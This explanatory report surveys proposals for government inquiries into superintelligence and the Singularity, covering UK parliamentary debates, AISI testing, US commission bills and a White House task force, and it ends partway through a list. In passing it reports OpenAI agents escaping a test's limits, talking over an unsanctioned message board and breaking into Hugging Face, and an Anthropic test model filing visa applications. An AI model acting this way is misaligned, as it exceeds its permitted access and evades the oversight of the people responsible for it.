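# Government inquiries into advanced AI and the Singularity: the proposals, and how such bodies have worked

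## Kinds of official inquiry, and what is meant by the Singularity

An official inquiry is a group of people that a government or parliament appoints to examine a question and report on it. Since at least 2011, people have been asking governments to appoint one to examine whether machines will soon surpass human intelligence, and what the state should do if they will. The many kinds of investigatory body (the general term for any such group, whatever its legal form) differ in who picks the members, whether a witness can refuse to appear, and what happens to the report.

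### The Singularity and related ideas

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that the human future becomes hard to foresee. People often use two other terms as synonyms for it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. A Singularity requires machines that improve themselves, but neither self-improvement nor superintelligence has to lead to one. Self-improvement might stall below the human level, and a superintelligence that arrived slowly, after decades of warning, might not bring a Singularity. The choice of term affects a committee's work, because it can study recursive self-improvement now by examining who does the work inside AI laboratories, but it can only forecast a Singularity.

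The argument behind the Singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument gives no reason to think that each round of improvement will be as large or as quick as the one before, and any inquiry would have to fill that gap.

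The name comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who credited John von Neumann with an earlier use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he might be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed. The hardware of 1992 could then be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress in computing would level off before anything woke up.

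Vinge doubted that governments could do much. He argued that even if every government understood the danger and feared it, progress would continue, because automation gives such an advantage in trade and war that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. This is a reasonable worry about one country acting alone. It is weaker in the case he was describing, where all governments act together, because it is less clear who else would get there first. Vinge did leave some room for policy, since he thought people could still influence the conditions in which the change began.

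### The forms an inquiry can take

Britain has an especially wide choice of kinds of inquiry. The House of Commons Library briefing *Statutory public inquiries* (Cowie, 2022) distinguishes inquiries held under the Inquiries Act 2005 from four kinds held outside it: ad hoc inquiries, committees of Privy Counsellors, royal commissions and departmental inquiries.

A royal commission is a formal inquiry that the Crown appoints, in practice on the government's decision. The Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions* counts 388 of them in Britain between 1830 and 1900, but only 37 between 1945 and 2000, three of them after 1979. Harold Wilson, who set up ten, complained that they "take minutes and waste years". Of the 37, four closed without reporting, and the rest most often took two to four years to produce a first report. At that pace, a commission appointed at the end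 of 2026 would report between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, when Vinge's range for the Singularity ends.

Royal commissions are stronger in Australia. Under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902*, the chair could summon any person from the start. The Australian government may appoint a commission on any matter connected with a public purpose or with the powers of the Commonwealth. New Zealand's Inquiries Act 2013 is similarly broad, covering "any matter of public importance", according to *Inquiries*, a guide by the law firm Franks Ogilvie. Either country could therefore hold an inquiry into a technology that does not yet exist.

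The British statutory inquiry is poorly suited to examining the Singularity. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may hold an inquiry where "particular events" have caused or could cause public concern, or where the public is concerned that such events may have occurred. Inquiries also usually look backward. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* cites Jason Beer, the leading barrister in the field, who lists three questions they address: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to prevent it from happening again. A minister could perhaps set up an inquiry into a particular AI accident and write its instructions broadly, but the accident would have to happen first. Public inquiries are nonetheless popular. Ministers across the UK have launched 63 since 2005, compared with 41 in the previous twenty years, and a record 27 were running or waiting to start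 in January 2026.

A committee of inquiry is a looser thing, a temporary group, mostly of outsiders, that ministers appoint to report on one question. The Warnock committee on embryo research took this form. Without a statute behind it a committee depends on witnesses who are willing to talk, but it is also quicker: statutory inquiries have taken on average twice as long as non-statutory ones, by the Institute for Government's count. A minister who finds that witnesses will not cooperate can convert a non-statutory inquiry into a statutory one, as happened with the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system. (In many European countries a "committee of inquiry" is something else, a committee of members of parliament.)

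Legislators can also investigate through select committees, groups of members that take evidence and publish recommendations. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains that a departmental committee in the House of Commons has up to 11 members, chooses its own subjects and continues for a whole parliament. The House of Lords also sets up special committees that study one issue and finish within a year, which is an advantage for a fast-moving subject. These committees can call witnesses, but a witness who refuses faces no legal or financial penalty, according to the Institute for Government's *European Parliamentary Committees of Inquiry*. The government normally replies within two months, but only by convention. Hansard's *Point of Order* records that when a member complained in June 2026 that the health department had ignored a report on cosmetic procedures, the Chair answered that she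 had no power to compel a response.

The nearest equivalent to a royal commission in the United States is the congressional commission. The term has no legal definition, but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines it as an independent body of several members that Congress sets up for a limited time to advise or commemorate. Congress appoints at least some of the members, and the commission reports to Congress. Congress has created more than 170 since 1989, including the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most can hold hearings and obtain information from government agencies, but Straus and Wolanin's *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (2022) found that Congress only occasionally gives them power to subpoena witnesses. Critics say that Congress uses commissions to avoid hard decisions and then ignores their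 advice.

The President or the head of an agency can set up a similar group, often called a task force, without asking Congress. Alan Greenspan's commission on Social Security reform began that way. Such a group can start quickly, but it typically reports only to the official who created it, so its findings can be dropped with little public notice.

A permanent advisory body has no end date and chooses at least some of its own subjects. One example is New Zealand's Law Commission, whose subjects are chosen either by the responsible minister or by the commission itself, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Different types of government reviews*. Such a body could study superintelligence without waiting for a minister to agree that the question is serious.

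| Form | Who appoints it | Who sits on it | Can it compel evidence? | How long it lasts | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission | The Crown, on the government's decision | People whom the government selects, usually from outside it | Usually in Australia and New Zealand; not in Britain without a statute | Until it reports, often two to four years in Britain | Britain has no fixed deadline |
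| Committee of inquiry | Ministers | Mostly outsiders | No | Until it reports | No formal process |
| UK statutory inquiry | A minister, under the 2005 Act | A chair, often a judge, alone or with a panel | Yes | Until the chair declares the work done or the minister ends it; often several years | No formal process for follow-up |
| Select committee (UK) | The House of Commons or House of Lords | Members of that House | It can call witnesses, but refusal carries no penalty | A parliament; about a year for a Lords special inquiry | The government, usually within two months, by convention |
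| Congressional commission | Congressional leaders, often with the executive | Experts, current or former officials, members of the public | Occasionally | Until a date that the statute sets | Congress receives the report and may leave it there |
| Executive task force (US) | The President or an agency head | Officials, outsiders or both | Only if a statute gives it the power | As long as its founder wishes | No; it reports to its founder |
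| Permanent advisory body | The government, often under a statute | Mostly experts | Depends on its statute | No end date | Depends on its statute |

### Inquiries, regulators and testing institutes

These bodies can make recommendations, but they cannot force a company to do anything about its products. Regulators enforce rules, using their continuing legal authority over an industry. A British statutory inquiry cannot decide whether somebody is liable for harm, although its panel may establish facts from which a court could infer liability.

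A testing institute measures what an AI model does under test conditions. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Associated Press (2026) put the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's own. Questions about whether the country should allow such models, and on what terms, belong to an inquiry or to ministers.

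In practice, measuring and advising overlap. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AISI believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This is a forecast that no test can settle. An inquiry could ask AISI how it reached this view, and ask people who disagree how they reached theirs.

### From request to law

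Only ministers can set up a British statutory inquiry, so anyone who wants one has to persuade the minister concerned. If the minister agrees, the next step is to write the terms of reference, which set out what the inquiry must examine, what it may not examine, and when it must finish. A statutory panel can use its powers only within these terms.

The members are appointed next, and there is often a delay before the inquiry gets started. In September 2026 an inquiry into a mental health trust in northern England still had no chair nine months after it was announced. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its opening session. The members then gather evidence from documents, witnesses and experts.

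The next stage is judgement, where an inquiry into the Singularity would differ most from an ordinary one. Its members would have to decide what is likely to happen, and how soon, while experts disagree, whereas investigators of a fire or a train crash have to decide what has already happened.

An inquiry's report sets out its findings and usually some recommendations. According to the Institute for Government, 54 British inquiries made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, about 59 each. The government response is the official reply that accepts, rejects or defers each recommendation. Some recommendations need a new law, so the government must draft a bill and find time for it in parliament, but nothing guarantees that it will. Cowie cites a 2017 Institute for Government finding that Britain had no formal process for following up an inquiry's conclusions, so follow-up tended to depend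 on the chair's initiative.

### Why the demands grew in 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got past the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile slowed some of their own work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training in August, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended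 its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Laboratory heads have commercial reasons to talk up their systems, so his word alone would not be enough for an inquiry, but by then the prime minister, Burnham, was making a similar claim. The Associated Press reported that he told MPs the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

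## British proposals for a committee on the Singularity or superintelligence, 2011–2026

In June 2011 a blogger called Singularity Utopia drew up a request for the British government to create a "Singularity Investigatory Committee". The blogger meant it for David Willetts, the minister for universities and science, who had answered an earlier letter by mentioning criticism of the Singularity in *The Economist*. The committee would first decide whether the Singularity was likely to happen within 35 years, or by 2046, and then whether its social and economic effects would be good or bad (Singularity Utopia, 2011, *Singularity Investigatory Committee*).

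Scientists, technologists, economists, psychologists and sociologists would sit on the committee. The blogger suggested four members, none of them known mainly for building AI systems. Recruitment would start with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The blogger named three others as essential: Martin Rees, an astronomer with a seat in the House of Lords; Philip Sadler, who had written a book about growth in a world without scarcity; and Aubrey de Grey, who works on reversing ageing.

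The two questions are good, and their order is sensible because a government can hardly plan for the effects of the Singularity without some idea of whether it is coming. A fixed period of 35 years would also have stopped the committee from saying only that the Singularity would happen eventually. The blogger's case for holding the inquiry was weaker, because the blogger had already answered the second question by declaring a firm conviction that the Singularity would greatly benefit humanity.

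The post also claims, without citing a survey, that most scientists believed the Singularity would happen and disagreed only about whether it would take 35 years or perhaps 100. To show Willetts that opinion was turning, the blogger pointed to an interview in which Vivek Kundra, the White House's chief information officer, answered "absolutely" when asked if he believed in the Singularity, and to a 2008 article in *The Economist* about machines outsmarting their makers by 2030. Neither is evidence of what scientists thought. In January 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable at all, and predicting superintelligence is a smaller claim than predicting the Singularity.

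The post does not reproduce Willetts's letter. The blogger published it before putting the new questions to him, so it does not show what he thought of the committee. The government never set up such a committee.

### Parliamentary committees in 2016 and 2018

In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The commission would be based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It would identify principles to govern the development and use of AI, advise the government and encourage public discussion.

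The MPs had taken up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. They worried that policymakers tend to examine a new technology too late to influence it, and hoped their inquiry came "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

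A standing commission deals with this worry better than the blogger's committee would have, because it could revise its views as the technology changed. A committee that reported in 2012 or 2013 would have given one forecast and disbanded. But the MPs wanted their commission to provide principles for the systems that companies were starting to sell. They thought the AI of 2016 was still "narrow and specific", and they did not ask the commission to judge whether machines would overtake people.

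Ministers did not create the commission, although they later set up two advisory bodies, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council, that covered some of the same topics. The committee's MPs had already complained that they could find no sign of a leadership council for robotics and autonomous systems, a year and a half after the government promised one in March 2015.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired a House of Lords committee on AI that reported in 2018. In January 2026 he told the House that this committee had recommended the "Warnock approach" and that, sadly, it had not been followed. He was referring to the committee on embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. He said this in one sentence, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and did not explain which part of Warnock's approach he meant. He could have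 meant her committee of outsiders, the strict legal limit it proposed or the regulator that followed. The best-known proposal in the 2018 report was a code of ethics for organisations that develop or use AI.

Lord Holmes, another member of the 2018 committee, has also held up Warnock as a model. In his speech on the *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, he recalled the work on the 2018 report and described IVF as a frightening technology that Britain had learned to regulate well. He gave this as his own example, so the speech does not confirm that the committee as a whole had recommended a new Warnock committee.

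### Baroness Harding's and Lord Tarassenko's requests in 2026

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, made a much clearer request on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had called a debate after the head of MI5 warned about AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, stop anyone from developing it in Britain and seek an international ban.

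Harding made a milder proposal, for ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to build a moral framework for advanced AI, and then a legal one. Hansard (2026) records that she understood why ministers resisted legislation, since technology might get round the rules and companies might invest elsewhere. She argued that Britain still had to ask whether it should do something as well as whether it could, and that Warnock's committee had shown how. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted for 40 years.

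Harding's list and the blogger's both include social scientists, but hers has ethicists and philosophers where the blogger's has scientists and technologists, because the two committees had different purposes. The blogger's would have made a forecast, which requires people who know the technology. Harding assumed that the technology might arrive and wanted people who could say what the country should allow. Her committee would still need some forecast, because a framework for machines that may be three years away will differ from one for machines that may be thirty years away.

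Lord Leong, who answered for the government, did not mention Warnock. He described the work of AISI and said he would write to peers about any questions he did not have time to answer, and place a copy in the Library. When Baroness Kidron pressed him on regulation at the end, he doubted that a single bill could cover all of AI. He thought that before deciding what regulation was required, ministers needed evidence from academics, companies and others, which is the kind of evidence a committee of inquiry gathers.

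Harding tried again on 26 January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to regulate superintelligent AI. According to Hansard, she asked whether ministers would consider a commission like Warnock's to establish ethical frameworks for superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that AISI looks at the science and implications of AI, works with other research institutes on the effects on society and the economy, and publishes its findings, and that this approach was "bearing great fruit". She did not reject the commission, and her only argument against it was to suggest that AISI was already doing the work.

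Three days later Hunt led a debate on an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. He and the Bishop of Hereford were in favour. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible in the short term, while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that if Britain and its allies stopped on their own, North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop it first.

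A commission could appeal to both sides. Hunt praised Harding's idea and repeated her argument that Warnock's framework had given Britain a competitive advantage in embryo research and fertility treatment. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, considered a moratorium unenforceable and supported a commission instead. The commission he proposed (Hansard, 2026) would investigate the ethics of superintelligent AI that can do a wide range of tasks. He excluded systems that are superhuman at one thing, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The Turing Institute could help run the commission, which would consult experts with very different views about how close superintelligence is. His examples were the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

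Tarassenko also asked the government to consult on regulating the next generation of general-purpose models, without waiting for the commission's report. The consultation would look at whether the law should compel companies to let AISI test their models for safety. At the time AISI relied on voluntary agreements.

Lloyd did not mention the commission in her reply. She acknowledged that peers had made many suggestions about regulation, said that the government was prepared to take further action, and declined to speculate about legislation before ministers had announced any. Ministers can appoint a committee of inquiry without legislation, so her reply did not address Tarassenko's proposal, though it would have been a fair answer to a request for a bill.

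Tarassenko returned to the subject on 3 February, the day an international panel chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published its second safety report. He told the House that general-purpose AI was improving faster than the panel's experts had anticipated. He asked whether it was time for the technology department to set up "a commission or working group of experts", convened jointly by AISI and the Turing Institute, to investigate the possible effects of this faster progress towards superintelligence.

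This request was smaller than his first. Tarassenko now proposed a working group instead of a commission, dropped the word "ethical", and included AISI as one of the hosts. These changes may have made the idea easier for the department to accept, but they also brought it closer to what ministers said AISI was already doing. Leong, who answered this time, told him that AISI tests frontier models against "clear red lines", including the ability to copy themselves and to deceive, and that it had carried out more than 30 such tests in the last couple of months (Hansard, 2026). On 8 January he had said that AISI had tested more than 30 models, without suggesting that the work was so recent. Again he neither accepted nor rejected the proposed body.

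Later in the exchange, Markham asked whether the government was getting "our best minds" to forecast where AI was going, so that the country could prepare. This was close to the first question the blogger asked in 2011. Leong answered that the government was spending £2 billion on AI projects, including £500 million on a unit that invests in British companies.

Ministers therefore had four chances to refuse a commission between 8 January and 3 February and never did, but they also gave no sign of intending to set one up. This is weak evidence of hostility, because a minister answering questions in the Lords is rarely free to announce a new public body on the spot. No minister argued that a commission would be too slow or too expensive, or that the question was too speculative, which leaves only their claim about AISI to assess.

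### Whether AISI already does the work

There is good evidence for the claim. By January 2026 AISI had staff and access to the leading companies' models, and those companies had used its tests to strengthen their safeguards. Lloyd told peers that AISI tracks the development of abilities that could help an AI system evade human control, and passes evidence of the most serious risks to the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. It also supports a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems reliable and in line with human values, and coordinates a network of similar institutes abroad. A new commission would start with none of this, and would probably have to ask AISI for much of its evidence.

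Harding did not criticise any of this work, but she argued in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) that scientific work can establish only what AI models do, not what they should do. She has the stronger argument on this point. If AISI found a model able to copy itself onto other computers, the finding would not tell ministers whether a company should be free to build or sell such a model, or what precautions would make it acceptable. Leong's red lines raise the same problem. Somebody had to decide that self-copying and deception were the abilities to worry about, and how much of each would be too much, but Leong did not explain who had decided or whether the public had any say.

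Lloyd's best reply is that AISI and its partners also study AI's effects on society and the economy, which does go beyond testing. But an estimate of how many jobs a technology will destroy doesn't settle whether the country should accept the loss. That decision is a matter for ministers and Parliament, and perhaps for a committee that advises them.

AISI would also find it hard to answer Harding's question, even if ministers asked it to. It is part of the government, so it cannot easily tell the public that the government's policy is mistaken. It also needs the goodwill of the companies whose work it would be judging, as long as it relies on their agreement to test models. Neville-Jones suggested that AISI and the Turing Institute should lead a national discussion because people would regard them as independent of government. That reasoning is more convincing for the Turing Institute than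 for AISI.

Harding's proposal also has problems. Warnock's committee dealt with clinics and laboratories in Britain, where Parliament could enforce limits. Leong acknowledged on 8 January that the main providers of frontier AI are American companies. A British commission could recommend what those companies may sell or build in Britain, but it could not stop them from building superintelligence elsewhere. Hunt hoped that other countries would follow Britain, as he believed they had followed Warnock. They might, but he also told the House that AI companies feel compelled to move faster because their competitors are. Companies under that pressure have a strong reason to ignore a foreign committee. This does not strengthen the government's case, however, since AISI has no power over those companies either.

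Another problem is how the commission would define its rule. Anyone can check whether an embryo has reached Warnock's 14-day limit, but there is no agreed measure of superintelligence. Viscount Camrose complained in the January debate that governments, companies and researchers do not even mean the same thing by "artificial general intelligence". Neither Harding nor Tarassenko suggested an equivalent to the 14 days. Leong's red lines might be a start, since AISI can test whether a model can copy itself.

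### From the summer to the AI Cabinet Committee

Over the rest of the year, a different demand attracted more attention. ControlAI, a campaign group that had helped Fairfax and Hunt prepare for their debates, wants a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence. In January, Clement-Jones said it had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. Fortune (2026) reported that by July more than 125 were backing a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, was leading the campaign through ControlAI.

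In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence that Alex Sobel had proposed. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused the ban, rather than a committee, because it was not the right approach.

Demanding both a ban and a commission is awkward, because people who want a ban have already decided what should happen, and a commission might reach a different conclusion or spend two years reaching the same one. A commission would make more sense to a government that rejects a ban but accepts that the question is serious. Ministers did not choose a commission in the autumn. On 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield answered a question from Lord Goldsmith about talks with other governments on the dangers of superintelligence. His answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial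 Intelligence* (2026), was much the same as Lloyd's in January. He said that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI would share what it learned with its counterparts abroad.

Parliament can look into the subject without the government's help, and one committee did touch on it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, invited the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to give evidence. In introducing him, it quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans, and wondered what this would mean for the human race. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), has other priorities. The summary covers harms that people already suffer, such as sexual deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. In it, the committee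 also complains that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI and calls for immediate action. These are reasonable priorities for a human rights committee, but they leave Harding's question unanswered.

By the end of November the government's tone had changed. In January Lloyd had treated even the definition of superintelligence as disputed. On 30 November, the day he warned MPs about recursive self-improvement, Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and had AISI publish its letter briefing him on the risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposals. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

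This principle is a claim about what AI should do, so Burnham had begun to answer Harding's question himself. Few people would disagree with it, but it settles very little. A company might claim to be in control because its staff can switch a model off, while a critic might insist that somebody must understand and approve each important decision the model makes. Burnham gave AISI the next step of publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. AISI will therefore help write standards as well as test models, so its work is harder to describe as purely scientific.

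In the same announcement Burnham created an AI Cabinet Committee, with himself as chair, "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". It has little in common with the committees that the blogger, the MPs and Harding had asked for. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who settle policy for the whole Cabinet. It meets in private and has no duty to hear witnesses or publish a report. It can get departments to act together, which no outside inquiry could do, and this may be useful because responsibility for AI is spread over so many of them. But its members belong to the government whose policy an inquiry would examine, and its stated purpose is based on Britain continuing to pursue the opportunities.

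The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack that Burnham believed AI tools had made possible. That day he ordered an urgent investigation into its cause, asked the department for an expert-led review of the lessons, and asked the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to commission a review of every department's defences. He announced no similar review of whether AI systems should be allowed to improve themselves.

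## American proposals for an AI commission, and the 2026 White House task force

Harding and Tarassenko raised their idea in speeches and questions, which left most of the design to ministers. Americans who want a commission usually have to be more exact, because the bill to create one must specify who appoints the members, what they study and when they report.

In June 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the National AI Commission Act in the House of Representatives. Each party would have chosen half of the 20 members, who would have recommended how the federal government should regulate AI. An earlier temporary body, the National Security Commission on AI, had already advised Congress but had concentrated on defence and competition with China. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without being passed.

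### The Economy of the Future Commission

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed a narrower plan on 11 March 2026. Their bill, the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (S. 4046), would create a commission in the legislative branch to recommend laws that deal with the economic changes AI causes. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 8345.

Congressional leaders would choose ten voting members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would pick three each, and the two minority leaders would pick two each. Every leader would have to include one sitting member of Congress, leaving six seats for outsiders with expertise in AI, education, retraining or tax. The deputy heads of four federal departments would sit without a vote. The bill repeatedly calls for "consensus" recommendations, but the commission would act by simple majority. A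 party that controls both houses would choose six of the ten voting members, who could in principle outvote the other party's four.

The commission could summon witnesses and demand documents. Its two co-chairs, one Democrat and one Republican, would both have to sign each subpoena. A witness who ignored a subpoena would commit the same offence as one who defies a committee of Congress. Federal agencies would have to hand over information on request. The usual laws on open meetings and public records would not apply, so companies could speak more freely, but outsiders would find it harder to check what they had said. Its budget would be $5.25 million.

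The members would first meet within 60 days of the bill becoming law and publish an interim report within seven months. That would leave them about five months to estimate how AI will change employment after five and ten years in each of roughly a thousand industries, and to state how confident they are. A final report would follow 13 months after enactment, and the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, Labor and Education would each have 60 days to send Congress an assessment of it. This duty to reply is firmer than the one that applies to most British inquiries.

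Warner and Rounds listed many subjects for the commission, including school education, unemployment insurance, electricity for data centres and self-driving vehicles, but not the Singularity or the loss of human control. Yet the commissioners could hardly forecast employment ten years ahead without some view of how capable AI will be by then. Their forecast would be very different if they assumed that AI systems would soon do most research and office work than if they assumed that firms would slowly adopt systems like today's. They would have to state their confidence, which would at least let them acknowledge this uncertainty.

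The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Warner introduced it. Both versions will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump set up his own body much faster, because he did not need Congress. On 29 September 2026 AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising outside audits and stronger internal controls. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not just machines that surpass people, and Trump has told federal officials to use the term in their documents, according to MeriTalk.

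Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor spent years as a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

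Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members under the charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two participants from outside the government are Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

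The task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Its charter reportedly also covers civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. It also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due by 12 February 2027.

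At that first official meeting, the members delegated much of the analysis to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. They asked it for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said that Sacks would lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. "Model control" is the task force's closest topic to Harding's concern, and it is one heading in a report by one group of presidential advisers for another.

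The vice chairs divided the remaining work. Michael is designing a system for laboratories to warn the government early about hacks and other failures, while Kupor covers critical infrastructure and Ferguson covers law enforcement. The Department of Labor will receive any findings on jobs. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

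The four leaders took a sterner tone with the companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes their warning that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Kupor has given the clearest account of what the task force might recommend. In a television interview on 12 October, he said the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for companies to vouch for their own safety work. He discussed having independent auditors report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He thought existing product liability law already addressed many of the issues. He opposed a broad slowdown because adversaries would continue to advance the technology.

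On 3 December members of the task force met six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out the commitments they agreed on, which are still voluntary. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

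### Serving officials compared with an independent commission

Speed is the best argument for using officials rather than an outside commission. The task force met 11 days after Trump announced it, while the Warner and Rounds bill has been pending for almost nine months. Clayton can also draw on the intelligence agencies, which an outside commission would have to ask for help.

Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority, but this matters less than it would for a group of private citizens, because some members have powers through their other jobs. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since created its own task force to coordinate its AI cases and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. Under its founding memorandum, summarised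 in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, that task force is also meant to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

The main weakness of the arrangement, as that instruction shows, is that the officials work for a president who has already decided much of what they are supposed to investigate. Trump opposes new regulation and wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that being first would help the country deal with the risks, particularly those from its adversaries. He may be right about China, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company, and an American lead would not have stopped them. Kupor publicly rejected a slowdown three days before the task force's first official meeting. An independent commission might well reach the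 same conclusion, but people who disagreed would have more reason to believe its members had considered the alternative.

The officials are also carrying out the accord while advising on whether the government should do more, so a finding that voluntary promises are inadequate would reflect badly on their own work. But by the end of January, less than two weeks before the report is due, they will know which companies have kept their promises. If they publish what they find, it will be better evidence than any commission could collect in the same time.

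Trump could, however, shelve the task force's report. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Warner and Rounds would require their commission to publish at least its interim report and send the final one to twelve congressional committees. Its members would be free to criticise the president, but they might divide along party lines because party leaders would choose them.

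### Zoë Baird's proposal

On 23 October, eight days after the task force's first meeting, Zoë Baird argued for an independent body in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and advised the commerce secretary under President Biden. She calls for a bipartisan commission that Congress would create and that would first report in six months. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and the private sector, including AI developers. Warner and Rounds would bar anyone with a financial interest in the commission's work, which would probably keep AI developers out.

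Baird wants the commission to answer four questions:

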